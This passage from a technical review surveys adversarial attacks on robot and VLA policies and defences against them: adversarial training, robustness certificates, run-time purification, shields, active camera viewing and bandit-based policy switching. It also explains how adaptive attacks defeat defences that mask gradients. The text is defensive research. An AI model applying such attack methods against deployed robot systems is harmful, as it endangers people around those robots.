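The test robot has four wheels, a camera and a laser rangefinder. A person switches it on and off with gestures, and while it is on, it follows the person at a distance of about one metre. One network classifies camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle". Another turns 541 laser distances into one of seven driving commands.

Lechner and colleagues trained the camera network with the one-step attack, allowing pixel values to change by at most 0, 1 or 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the laser network they used four safety levels. Level 0 is ordinary training. Level 1 forbids driving forward when three neighbouring rays measure less than 20 centimetres, and level 2 forbids it when a single ray does. Level 3 extends level 2 to scans in which the other rays reach up to 4 metres instead of 3. They then tested the robot in seven scenarios chosen separately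 for each network, including a narrow hallway and direct sunlight.

| Network | Training | Validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | ε = 0 | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera | ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera | ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Laser | level 0 | 84.7% | 7 of 7 completed |
| Laser | level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 completed |
| Laser | level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 completed |
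| Laser | level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 completed |

The count of misread gestures includes only those that wrongly switched the robot on or off. With $\varepsilon = 2$, these occurred in all seven scenarios, which fits the prediction of transient errors. The laser networks failed in a more orderly way, with each one failing every scenario that a less strict one had failed. Levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, near the edge of their safety domains. With so few scenarios, chance could explain the drop from seven successes to five, but not the drop to none.

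The ordinary laser network completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The networks trained at levels 1 to 3 provably never do this, though they performed worse in the scenarios.

The camera experiment is weaker evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the network classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three classes, so the robot lost accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs. An attack can then succeed through the frozen layers, as it did on the iCub. The camera result may therefore be due more to this partial retraining than to adversarial training itself.

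### The reassessment of 2022

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer techniques change the earlier conclusion. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. They trained 456 models on three tasks, and this time they retrained all layers of the gesture classifier.

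In a driving simulator, each network steered a car by camera for 100 runs in each of four conditions. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons in their training data. No network adversarially trained with a large perturbation budget drove safely. Adversarial training made the results even worse in autumn and at night, which the training data did not cover. Larger networks and the vision transformer performed better than the small network when trained with large budgets.

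The results differ for the gesture task. The table shows clean accuracy on 459 new images and accuracy on validation images under a multi-step attack with $\varepsilon = 8$.

| Network (parameters) | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small (22 million) | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ResNet50 (24 million) | ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
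| ViT-Large (304 million) | ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The last network is about 5 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network, but almost 89 points more accurate under attack. It is no less accurate on clean images than the same large network after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack can exceed its clean accuracy because the two columns use different images. Several smaller networks collapsed to about 41% clean accuracy, which is also the share of "idle" images in the test set. They had probably learned to answer "idle" for every image, so perturbations could not change their answers.

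Lechner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the improvements "by an order of magnitude". That is fair for the driving and laser tasks, where networks up to 16 times larger gained only a few points and none with a safety guarantee reached the 80% the robot needs. It does not fit their best gesture classifier. A stronger attack might lower that classifier's 89.7%, but the result suggests that the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on network size. VLAs are far larger than any network in this study.

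### Fine-tuning large robot policies

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, applied a form of adversarial training to π0, the flow-matching VLA. Their loss has three parts:

$$L(o, a) + \lambda_{\text{out}} \max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03} L(o, a+\delta) + \lambda_{\text{in}} \max_{\omega} L(\omega(o), a)$$

The term $L(o,a)$ is the usual flow-matching loss on a clean observation $o$ and a demonstrated action $a$, and it maintains ordinary performance. The next term uses PGD to find the small error $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and adds it to the demonstrated action. The last term disturbs the observation or the instruction with a change $\omega$ that should not alter the correct action. Guo and colleagues also add PGD noise of up to 8/255 to the images.

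At each training step, the software scores each type of disturbance by how much it has raised the loss so far, plus a bonus for types it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest score. This rule comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which concerns a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. The method of selection matters a good deal, since training on randomly selected input disturbances did no better overall than ordinary π0 in tests of 17 types of disturbance on LIBERO. In the table, the averages for each group are recalculated from the individual results.

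| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Actions (5 types) | 44.5% | 44.3% | 53.3% |
| Observations (6 types) | 62.6% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Environment (3 types) | 74.8% | 67.2% | 76.9% |
| Instructions (3 types) | 80.9% | 69.3% | 88.5% |
| All 17 types | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

The clean success rate fell by only half a point. It also fell little with the encoder that Xu and colleagues retrained against patches. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and RobustVLA on demonstrations of one task on a real arm, then disturbed them. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of runs and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100, the success rates were 65% and 95%, so more data closed only part of the gap.

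These results don't show how the policy would perform against an attacker. The tests used preset noise, blur, dead pixels and rephrased instructions, not perturbations optimised against the finished model. Several of the test disturbances were also of kinds used in training. Performance on undisturbed inputs fell only slightly, which may be partly because the training aimed at robustness to disturbances like these rather than to attacks.

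*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) shows why a test with real attacks is needed. Kalra and colleagues attacked five kinds of policy trained on demonstrations, each with a single perturbation, prepared in advance, that changed no pixel by more than 16/256. Diffusion Policy's success rate at moving a soda can between bins fell from 97% to 0% under attack, but was 99% under random noise with the same limit. They name adversarial training as future work, and their limit is twice the one Guo and colleagues used in training.

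### Does theory force a trade-off?

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims that some trade-off is unavoidable for every VLA. The argument uses mutual information $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Capability is the information that the policy's action $A$ carries about the expert's action $A^*$. Robustness is the information that $A$ carries about the attacked action $\tilde A$, minus what it carries about the perturbation $\delta$. With $X$ and $\tilde X$ as the clean and attacked observations and $H$ as entropy, the theorem is

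$$I(A^*;A) + \big[I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta)\big] \ \le\ H(A^*) + I(X;\tilde X)$$

The proof shows that capability is at most $H(A^*)$ and robustness is at most $I(X;\tilde X)$, then adds the two limits. It doesn't show that one quantity must fall when the other rises, so a policy could in principle reach both limits. For OpenVLA with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the combined limit is about 5,000 nats (a unit of information), and Tai estimates the policy's capability at about 7.5. A tighter version for OpenVLA's own image encoder gives 86 to 142 nats at 8/255, and capability is 5% to 9% of that. Current policies are far below these limits, so the theorem doesn't explain the losses that Lechner and colleagues measured. Tai also says adversarial fine-tuning usually reduces clean accuracy by 5% to 15%, but cites no source.

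### Certificates

Adversarial training can't rule out a perturbation that nobody has tried. A certificate can, for a stated bound. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that

$$\|\pi(x) - \pi(x')\| \ \le\ K\,\|x - x'\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. A perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can then move the action by at most $K\varepsilon$. Multiplying a limit for each layer gives a valid $K$, the same product that Shi and colleagues used to keep their adversary smooth. For deep networks the result is often uselessly large. Ten layers that can each double a change give $K = 2^{10} = 1024$, even if no real input makes all ten do so at once.

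A tighter method, interval bound propagation, follows the range of possible values through the network from one particular input. If a unit computes $2a - 3b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.15 and 0.25, its output lies between 0.05 and 0.75. The software repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the action. Lechner and colleagues used this method for their laser network. The ranges still grow too wide, because the method ignores that $a$ and $b$ may change together when they depend on the same input.

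A policy may be robust even if no one can prove it. One of Zhang and colleagues' Pong policies still scored the maximum of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255, but they could not certify any of its actions.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The robot adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before the policy sees it. If the perturbation is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy clean observation and the noisy attacked one have nearly the same distribution, so the policy must behave nearly the same on both. If an outcome has probability $p$ without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

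$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to whole runs, including runs in which the attacker watches what happens and adapts. Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the combined size of all perturbations during the run. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time with the noise added, and the attacker's total budget equals $\sigma$, the robot still succeeds at least 74% of the time. If the total budget is $2\sigma$, the guarantee falls to 36%.

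Related methods certify the total reward. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the average total reward or on a chosen percentile of it. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a larger $\sigma$ makes policies more robust up to a point, after which the noise itself lowers the reward.

The shared budget is a severe restriction for camera images. Changing each of 150,528 input numbers by 1/255 gives an L2 perturbation of about 1.5 per image, or about 15 over 100 images. Useful certification against a perturbation that large would need $\sigma$ of about 15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and that much noise would completely obscure the image. Smoothing is more practical for policies whose input is a few dozen joint angles and speeds.

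### From one step to a whole task

Suppose a policy's output is a speed in metres per second, and a certificate gives it a sensitivity of $K = 4$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attacker can change the speed by at most $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$ at each step. The robot acts ten times a second, so the input gain, which converts an action error into a position error, is 0.1. Each step therefore adds at most 0.02 metres to the position error $e$. What happens to the error already there depends on the loop. Let $\rho$ be the factor by which the robot and its policy together multiply an existing error in one step:

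$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + 0.1 \times 0.2$$

If the attacker pushes in the same direction every time and the error starts at zero, the results are as follows.

| Steps | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 m | 0.2 m | 0.25 m |
| 50 | 0.20 m | 1.0 m | 4.2 m |
| 100 | 0.20 m | 2.0 m | 52 m |

With $\rho = 0.9$, the error settles at $0.02/(1-0.9) = 0.2$ metres, where each step removes as much error as the attacker adds. With $\rho = 1.05$, it reaches $0.02 \times (1.05^{100}-1)/0.05 \approx 52$ metres after 100 steps, though a real robot would hit something long before then. The certificate is the same in both cases, and the attacker never exceeds the budget. To keep the error within 0.2 metres for 100 steps with $\rho = 1.05$, the defender would need a budget or a sensitivity about 260 times smaller.

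The per-step certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the bound changes the action by more than 0.2. It does not guarantee that the robot stays near its path, which also requires a loop that shrinks errors, or that the unattacked action is any good, as Lechner and colleagues' level 3 network shows. The value of $\rho$ can also differ between situations, so an arm that corrects itself easily in free space may lose that ability once it is pushing a needle through tissue. If a policy was trained on a fixed set of demonstrations, an error can take it into situations the demonstrations never covered. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is why π0 is so sensitive to noise in its actions. Noise of 0.05, or 2.5% of the allowed range, cut its success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely.

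### Attackers who ignore the bound

A common objection to this approach is that real attackers have no reason to stay within an L∞ bound. Patch attacks such as *VLA-Hijack* (2026), whose patch covers 5% of the image, far exceed any usable bound, so a certificate for small perturbations gives no guarantee against them.

The bound still limits one class of attack, which does a lot of damage when nobody defends against it. Kalra and colleagues' perturbations stayed within the bound and reduced average success by at least 65% on every task. To alter a surgeon's video feed without the surgeon noticing, an attacker has to keep the changes small. If the policy withstands small changes, the attacker must make larger ones, which people and detectors are more likely to spot.

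For camera images, the reply is only partly convincing, because authenticating the video stops such attacks on the network link without reducing accuracy on unperturbed images. The bound makes more sense for body sensors, where it can represent a physical quantity, such as the ordinary error in ANYmal's tilt estimate. A controller that withstands every error of that size is safer even when nobody is attacking.

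## Run-time repair of inputs and actions, tested by informed attackers

Adversarial training and certification take place before the robot starts work. Other defences act while the robot is running and leave the policy unchanged. They repair a suspicious observation before the policy reads it, replace a dangerous action after the policy has chosen it, or gather more observations before deciding. The check of the camera image against the joint readings, described with the patch attacks, is one example. An engineer can add such a defence to a finished policy without retraining it, but it's hard to measure how much it helps, because standard attacks often fail against these systems for reasons unrelated to robustness. The clearest evidence of this comes from image classifiers.

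### A re-test of nine classifiers

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine published image-classifier defences that do extra computation for each input. The results show how tests can overestimate the robustness of such defences. They don't show how a defended robot behaves in a closed loop, because a classifier labels one image and stops.

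The defences fall into two categories. Input purification alters the image before it reaches a fixed classifier. Model adaptation alters the classifier's parameters or its activations (the numbers its layers pass on) to suit the input. Five of the nine defences do this by gradient descent, with between one and 40 steps per image. Seven use a helper network, for instance one that estimates whether an image looks clean, and three use randomness. The extra work made the classifiers between 2 and 518 times slower. At the largest slowdown, a network that needs 10 milliseconds per image would take over five seconds, which is far too slow for most robots.

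### How a weak model can defeat a gradient attack

A defence can hide the gradient that an attacker would follow without making the network less sensitive, a problem researchers call obfuscated gradients. Suppose a network outputs twice its input, and a defence first rounds the input to the nearest 0.1. An input of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and the output is 1.0. Tiny changes to the input leave the output at 1.0, so the gradient is zero and PGD never takes a step. The tester may conclude that the defence works, but an input of 0.56, only 0.04 away, rounds to 0.6 and gives 1.2.

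The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the output but computes the gradient as if the awkward step had returned its input unchanged. In the example this gives a gradient of 2, which points the right way. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation. If the defence has many optimisation steps, the gradient through all of them can also shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

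One of the nine defences raises the classifier's confidence in whichever label it already prefers. Apart from rare numerical errors, the preferred label stays the same, so the defence can't correct a wrong one. It pushes the confidence close to 100% almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and leaves gradient attacks with little to follow. The developers reported that the classifier labelled 79.2% of attacked images correctly. Croce and colleagues then used an attack that uses only the final label, not the gradient, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

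### The closed-loop-control defence

Chen, Li and Zhang proposed a model-adaptation defence in 2021 that borrows its name from control engineering. Its loop runs through the layers of the network, not through the physical world. The idea is that an adversarial image disturbs the activations a little in the early layers and more in each later one. The defence therefore adds a correction $u_i$ to the output of each layer $f_i$:

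$$z_{i+1} = f_i(z_i) + u_i$$

It chooses the corrections by comparing each layer's activations with a simplified reconstruction that keeps only the main patterns found in ordinary images. Several steps of gradient descent adjust all the $u_i$ together to reduce the difference, and the network then makes its final prediction.

Chen, Li and Zhang claimed 50% accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. They argued that an attacker could not adapt to the defence, because the attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero and because the gradients were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments, since the classifier may still be wrong when the corrections are not zero, and an attacker can use an approximate gradient.

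They had to train their own classifier, because no finished one was public, and search for settings that the paper left out. Their version labelled 89.1% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it in three ways, each with a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|
| 20-step PGD against the plain classifier, with the resulting images passed to the defended one | 34.5% |
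| 20-step PGD against the defended classifier, with BPDA | 9.5% |
| A stronger variant of PGD (APGD) against the defended classifier, with BPDA | 5.6% |

The defence scored 34.5% in the transferred test, where the plain classifier scored 0%, but only 5.6% under the adaptive attack. That attack let the defence choose its corrections, treated them as constants, and computed the gradient of the final prediction only. This ignores how changes to the image alter the corrections, yet it removed most of the gain. The re-test isn't an exact copy of the original system, whose claimed accuracy was higher, but differences in training can't explain the drop because both scores came from the same network.

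The other eight defences had a budget of 8/255. The right-hand column gives the accuracy of the same classifier without its defence.

| What the defence does to each input | Slowdown | Reported | Re-test | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the last layers into a stable state | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Moves the image to raise the loss for all labels at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
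| Raises confidence in the preferred label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the answers for two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step towards "clean", as judged by a helper network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Takes ten such steps | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores the similarity between altered copies | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

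Five of these classifiers were already robust through training, and the run-time defence improved none of them and made four slightly worse. The generative model did protect an ordinary classifier, but 33.7% is well below what adversarial training alone achieves. Croce and colleagues still consider run-time defences a promising line of research.

### Detecting and denoising false observations

A robot has one advantage over a classifier: its observations form a sequence, so a false reading may not fit the readings before it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a defence that places two small recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations, in front of an unchanged policy.

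The detector learns to reproduce the sequences of observations that the policy receives in normal operation. At run time it tries to reproduce the latest sequence, and it raises an alarm if any number differs from the original by more than a threshold. The denoiser runs only after an alarm. It estimates the true observation from the sequence so far, and the policy acts on that estimate. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal runs and computed attacks on the recordings afterwards, so no robot had to fall during data collection.

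They tested five simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each had two policies, from the learning algorithms PPO (which gives randomised policies) and TD3 (deterministic ones). The attacker could change each observed number by between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the robot, and attacked only when the expected future reward was low. There were four attacks:

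- The opposite attack pushes the action as far as possible from the original one.
- The Q-function attack looks for the action with the lowest estimated future reward.
- The optimal attack uses a learned adversary, as Shi and colleagues did with ANYmal.
- The enchanting attack is a version of Lin and colleagues' planned steering attack.

The denoiser's training data contained only the opposite and Q-function attacks, but its errors on the other two were similar.

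Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their original reward. The defence raised the reward under attack in every case where the attacker did not know about it. Xiong and colleagues also compared the defence with the earlier method that trains a policy and its attacker in alternation. The defended policies had a higher worst-case reward in five of ten comparisons, but in one of the five that used PPO policies.

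The informed attacker targets the denoiser and policy as one network and also tries to avoid triggering the detector. In the worst case, on the ant, this lowered the reward by a further 28%. But the reward rose in 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack. An attacker who knows more about a system should never do worse, since the old attack is still available, so these increases suggest that the informed attack was weak. Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the randomness in their two networks and the difficulty of fooling the detector and policy together, but they don't describe averaging over the randomness, which is the standard remedy. The attack may also contain a mistake. In the main text, the attacker is supposed to make the detector's reconstruction error small, but in the appendix's formulas it tries to make a similar quantity large. If the experiments followed the appendix,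 part of the optimisation did nothing to hide the attack and may have made it easier to detect.

The figure is fairer if the attacker can use whichever version works better. For the PPO policies, the table therefore shows the lowest reward over the four attacks. The right-hand column is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Robot (PPO policy) | Defended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, uninformed attacker | Defended, better of both attacks |
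|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 | about 2,200 |
| Walker | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 | about 1,170 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 | 1,695 |

By this calculation, the defended PPO policies keep between 19% and 69% of their normal reward, and the TD3 policies between 31% and 86%. That is much better than no defence, but a proper adaptive attack might lower these numbers considerably.

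The paper also proves that the loss of reward is at most a constant times the denoiser's largest error over all allowed perturbations, including those designed to fool it. The experiments, however, measured average errors on four known attacks. The proof also assumes that the denoiser always runs, so it doesn't cover attacks that the detector misses.

### Overriding unsafe actions with a shield

Two years earlier, the same four researchers had tried intervening on the policy's actions rather than its inputs. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that lets the original policy act until the shield detects a dangerous state, then hands control to a backup policy. The shield treats the original policy as a black box.

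Building the defence starts with a search for weaknesses in the policy. The search takes a safe run, shifts the robot's physical state slightly at some moment, and lets the policy continue from there. A safety score measures how close the robot came to violating a rule. The humanoid must keep its body above a height of 0.78, so its score for a run is its lowest height minus 0.78. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses the scores of past attempts to choose the next shift, and tries 40 shifts for each state in the run. A classifier then learns to tell states on safe runs from states that follow a successful shift. The backup policy trains by trial and error, with rewards for returning to states that the classifier labels safe.

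Xiong and colleagues built shields for 20 simulated controllers, including an F-16 fighter's collision-avoidance system and groups of cars driving in formation. They measured the share of attacks found on the original policy that the shield stopped. They also ran a new search for attacks against the policy and shield together, and reported the reduction in unsafe states found. The learning algorithm is in brackets where a robot had several controllers.

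| Controller | Random shifts that cause a violation | Searched shifts that cause one | Known attacks stopped | Reduction in a fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopper (PPO) | 0.41% | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Ant (DDPG) | 0.42% | 4.43% | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16 | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 0.03% | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

The two measures agree for the pendulum and the F-16, although the pendulum's 100% is based on a short search. They differ widely for the humanoid, whose shield stops nine out of ten known attacks, but a new search still finds 77% as many unsafe states as before. ANYmal's blind controller had the same problem after retraining.

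No shield can prevent every failure, because a robot that is already falling fast enough will fall whatever it does. A shield can also intervene too often. On the ant, a more cautious detector stopped more attacks but cut the reward sharply. On the hopper and the humanoid, it made the robot less safe, because the backup policy had learned to get the original policy out of trouble and not to walk on its own. At the normal setting, the shield changed the reward by only about 6% on average.

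This matters for evasion attacks, which the study didn't test. Its attacker moves the robot's body and leaves the sensor readings accurate, whereas an evasion attacker would falsify the readings that both the policy and the shield's detector use. Such an attacker could try to hide a dangerous state from the detector, or to trigger the detector all the time, which on the hopper would leave an unreliable backup policy in charge. A shield needs at least one sensor that the attacker can't reach, like the joint sensors in the defence against patches.

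### Moving the camera to get a better view

An adversarial patch works best from certain directions, so a robot that can move its camera has an extra way to respond. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system called REIN-EAD to do this. One network combines the current image with a running summary of the earlier ones and gives its best answer, such as the name of an object. Another reads the summary and decides how to turn the camera. If $L_t$ is the error of the answer at step $t$, the reward for the camera's movement is

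$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

with $\gamma$ the discount factor. A view that reduces the error earns a positive reward. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the first error minus the discounted last one, so the camera gains nothing by making the answer worse and then better again. The system takes up to 16 steps, and its training data includes patches computed in advance.

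The tests used rendered scenes and measured only perception, so no robot had to grasp or avoid anything. In face recognition, the patch covered 8% of the image, and the attacker tried either to pass as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid recognition (dodging). The camera could turn only within limits that kept the patch in view. In object classification, the patch covered 20% of the object's outline as seen from the front, and the camera could move up to 90° to either side. The table gives the attacker's success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

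| Task | No defence, adaptive attack | Best single-view defence, adaptive attack | REIN-EAD, strongest standard attack | REIN-EAD, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 100% | 48.8% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Dodging | 100% | 78.9% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Objects | 100% | 45.1% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

Without a patch, REIN-EAD was about as accurate as the undefended models. It also stayed accurate at detecting cars in a driving simulator under four attacks, with an average precision of about 82%, compared with 28% to 39% for the undefended detector.

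Moving the camera at random gave much less protection than REIN-EAD. A patch designed to work from many angles succeeded in 77% of impersonation attempts against a system that averaged over random views, but in only 7% against REIN-EAD. The gain therefore comes from choosing the views and combining them well. The face tests used about 100 pairs of faces, so gaps of a few percentage points between good defences mean little.

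The adaptive attacks were more thorough than those on the denoiser. In one, the attacker assumed that the camera moves at random and optimised a patch to work on average over such movements. Two others targeted single parts of the system, one by corrupting the running summary and the other by making the camera network choose not to move. Yang and colleagues also attacked the whole system with exact gradients, but only over four steps. Storing the intermediate results of four steps takes nearly 90 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they recomputed the results when needed, but they still couldn't attack all 16 steps. The full-length defence has therefore not been tested against the most direct attack, and the 7.4% and 14.4% are lower limits on what an attacker can achieve. On the object task, the adaptive attack did almost seven times as well as the standard ones, which supports this caution.

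Active viewing also delays a robot arm's task while the wrist camera looks around for 16 steps. It would probably help less against an object with a misleading texture on every side, like the sphere in the patch experiments, than against a patch on one side.

### What a fair test needs

An attacker who knows of a defence can always ignore that knowledge, so an evaluation should report the lowest result over all attacks, old and new. Croce and colleagues see it as a sign that the test has gone wrong when an adaptive attack does less harm than the ordinary one, or when a one-step attack beats a many-step one.

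Transferred attacks are useful only as a starting point. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, returns the original image whenever its attack fails, so testers who transferred its output from a robust classifier to a defended one were mostly testing the defended one on clean images. The defence that settles the last layers into a stable state had an accuracy of 60.9% in this test, but 52.2% when given the strongest perturbations found, whether or not they had succeeded. Transfer can also depend on direction. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on simulated hoppers, only 13% of the unsafe states found on one controller were also unsafe for a second, while 98% of those found on the second were unsafe for the first. Testing the second controller only on states found on the first would have made it look very robust.

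The attack should cover everything between the sensor and the motor, including the detector, the denoiser or backup policy, and any rule that switches between them. If exact gradients are unavailable, the tester can use approximate ones, average over randomness, and check the result with a gradient-free black-box attack. For the defence that compares two altered copies of an image, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images from the purification. Accuracy under their attack was 3.7%, compared with 51.0% in the published test. On a robot, the test also has to run for the whole task, since an attacker can choose when to attack.

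The comparison with the undefended policy should use the same perturbation budget and an equally determined attacker. This is difficult when the defence is slow. If a defence makes each prediction 50 times slower, each step of the attack slows down too, so a tester with a fixed amount of computing time runs a much weaker attack. One defended classifier scored 29.1% in the re-test and 25.0% after the researchers gave the attack 1,000 iterations and ten restarts.

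Croce and colleagues suggest that the defender's extra computation could become a strength if it forces the attacker to compute even more. An attacker who alters live video frame by frame may then be too slow to keep up, but one who prints a patch can spend weeks computing it.

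## Shifting control between several trained policies during operation

A defender can keep several trained policies and use experience to choose which one runs. This goes further than a shield, which hands control to a backup policy when it detects danger. The defender adjusts only the mixture weights (the probability of choosing each policy) and leaves the networks fixed. The main motive is that adversarial training often makes a policy perform worse when no attacker is present, which is most of the time for most robots. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) built such a system, PROTECTED, for simulated walking robots in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*.

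### Regret

PROTECTED works in episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, with up to $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total reward, called the return, is at most $H$. The attacker $\nu$ shows the policy a false state from an allowed set, as in Zhang and colleagues' model. $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$.

Suppose a fast policy earns 100% of the maximum return without an attack and 20% under a strong one, while a cautious policy earns 60% either way. Training for the worst case selects the cautious policy. If an attacker then strikes in only 10 of 100 episodes, the fast policy would have averaged 92% and the cautious one 60%, so the choice cost 32 points per episode. Regret measures this cost. For $T$ episodes in which the robot ran policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^T$ against attackers $\nu^1, \dots, \nu^T$, it is

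$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi,\nu^t) - J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\big)$$

The maximum is attained by the single policy in the class $\Pi$ that would have done best over all $T$ episodes. A defender wants the average regret per episode to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, because the robot then does about as well as if it had used that policy from the start.

### Why the set of policies has to be limited

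Liu and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, no algorithm can guarantee this efficiently. For any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, no algorithm can keep the regret below a polynomial in the problem size times $T^{\alpha}$ against every attacker.

In the proof, the robot must pick the right one of two actions at every step, and it gets a reward at the end only if every choice was right. The attacker shows it the same meaningless state each time. With 20 choices there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences, and the robot can do little better than try them one after another. A policy that happens to contain the right sequence earns the full reward every time, and the regret formula compares the robot with that policy.

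The result holds even when the attacker can swap each state for only one other, but it requires that the true and false states lead to very different outcomes. It may not apply if the perturbations are small and similar states have similar consequences, a case Liu and colleagues leave open. The result is therefore more worrying for a robot whose camera image an attacker can replace than for one whose joint readings are slightly wrong.

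### The EXP3 update

The defender can get a guarantee by comparing the robot's performance only with that of the best policy in a small finite set $\tilde\Pi$. The task then becomes an adversarial bandit problem, in which the defender repeatedly chooses a policy and an opponent may change the payoffs at any time. PROTECTED uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for this problem.

At the start of episode $t$, the software draws a policy at random according to the mixture weights $\omega^t$, which are equal at first. The robot runs that policy for the whole episode and records the return $R^t$. The software then computes an estimated return for every policy in the set:

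$$\hat R^t(\pi) = \begin{cases} R^t/\omega^t(\pi) & \text{if } \pi \text{ ran in episode } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The new mixture weights depend on the sum of all the estimates so far, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets how quickly they move:

$$\omega^{t+1}(\pi) = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R^s(\pi)\big)}{\sum_{\pi'\in\tilde\Pi}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R^s(\pi')\big)}$$

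Dividing by $\omega^t(\pi)$ corrects for how rarely a policy runs. A policy that runs in one episode out of five is credited with five times its return when it runs, so its average credit per episode equals its true return.

Suppose five policies have weights of 0.2 each, $\eta = 0.1$, and returns are fractions of the maximum. If one policy runs and earns 0.8, its estimated return is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Its weight rises to $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+4) \approx 0.27$, and the others drop to about 0.18 each. If it had earned only 0.3, its weight would still have risen, to about 0.23. Any policy with a positive return gains weight in the episodes it runs, but one with higher returns gains it faster.

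### What the guarantee is worth

For a set of $K$ policies, the expected average regret against the best policy in the set satisfies

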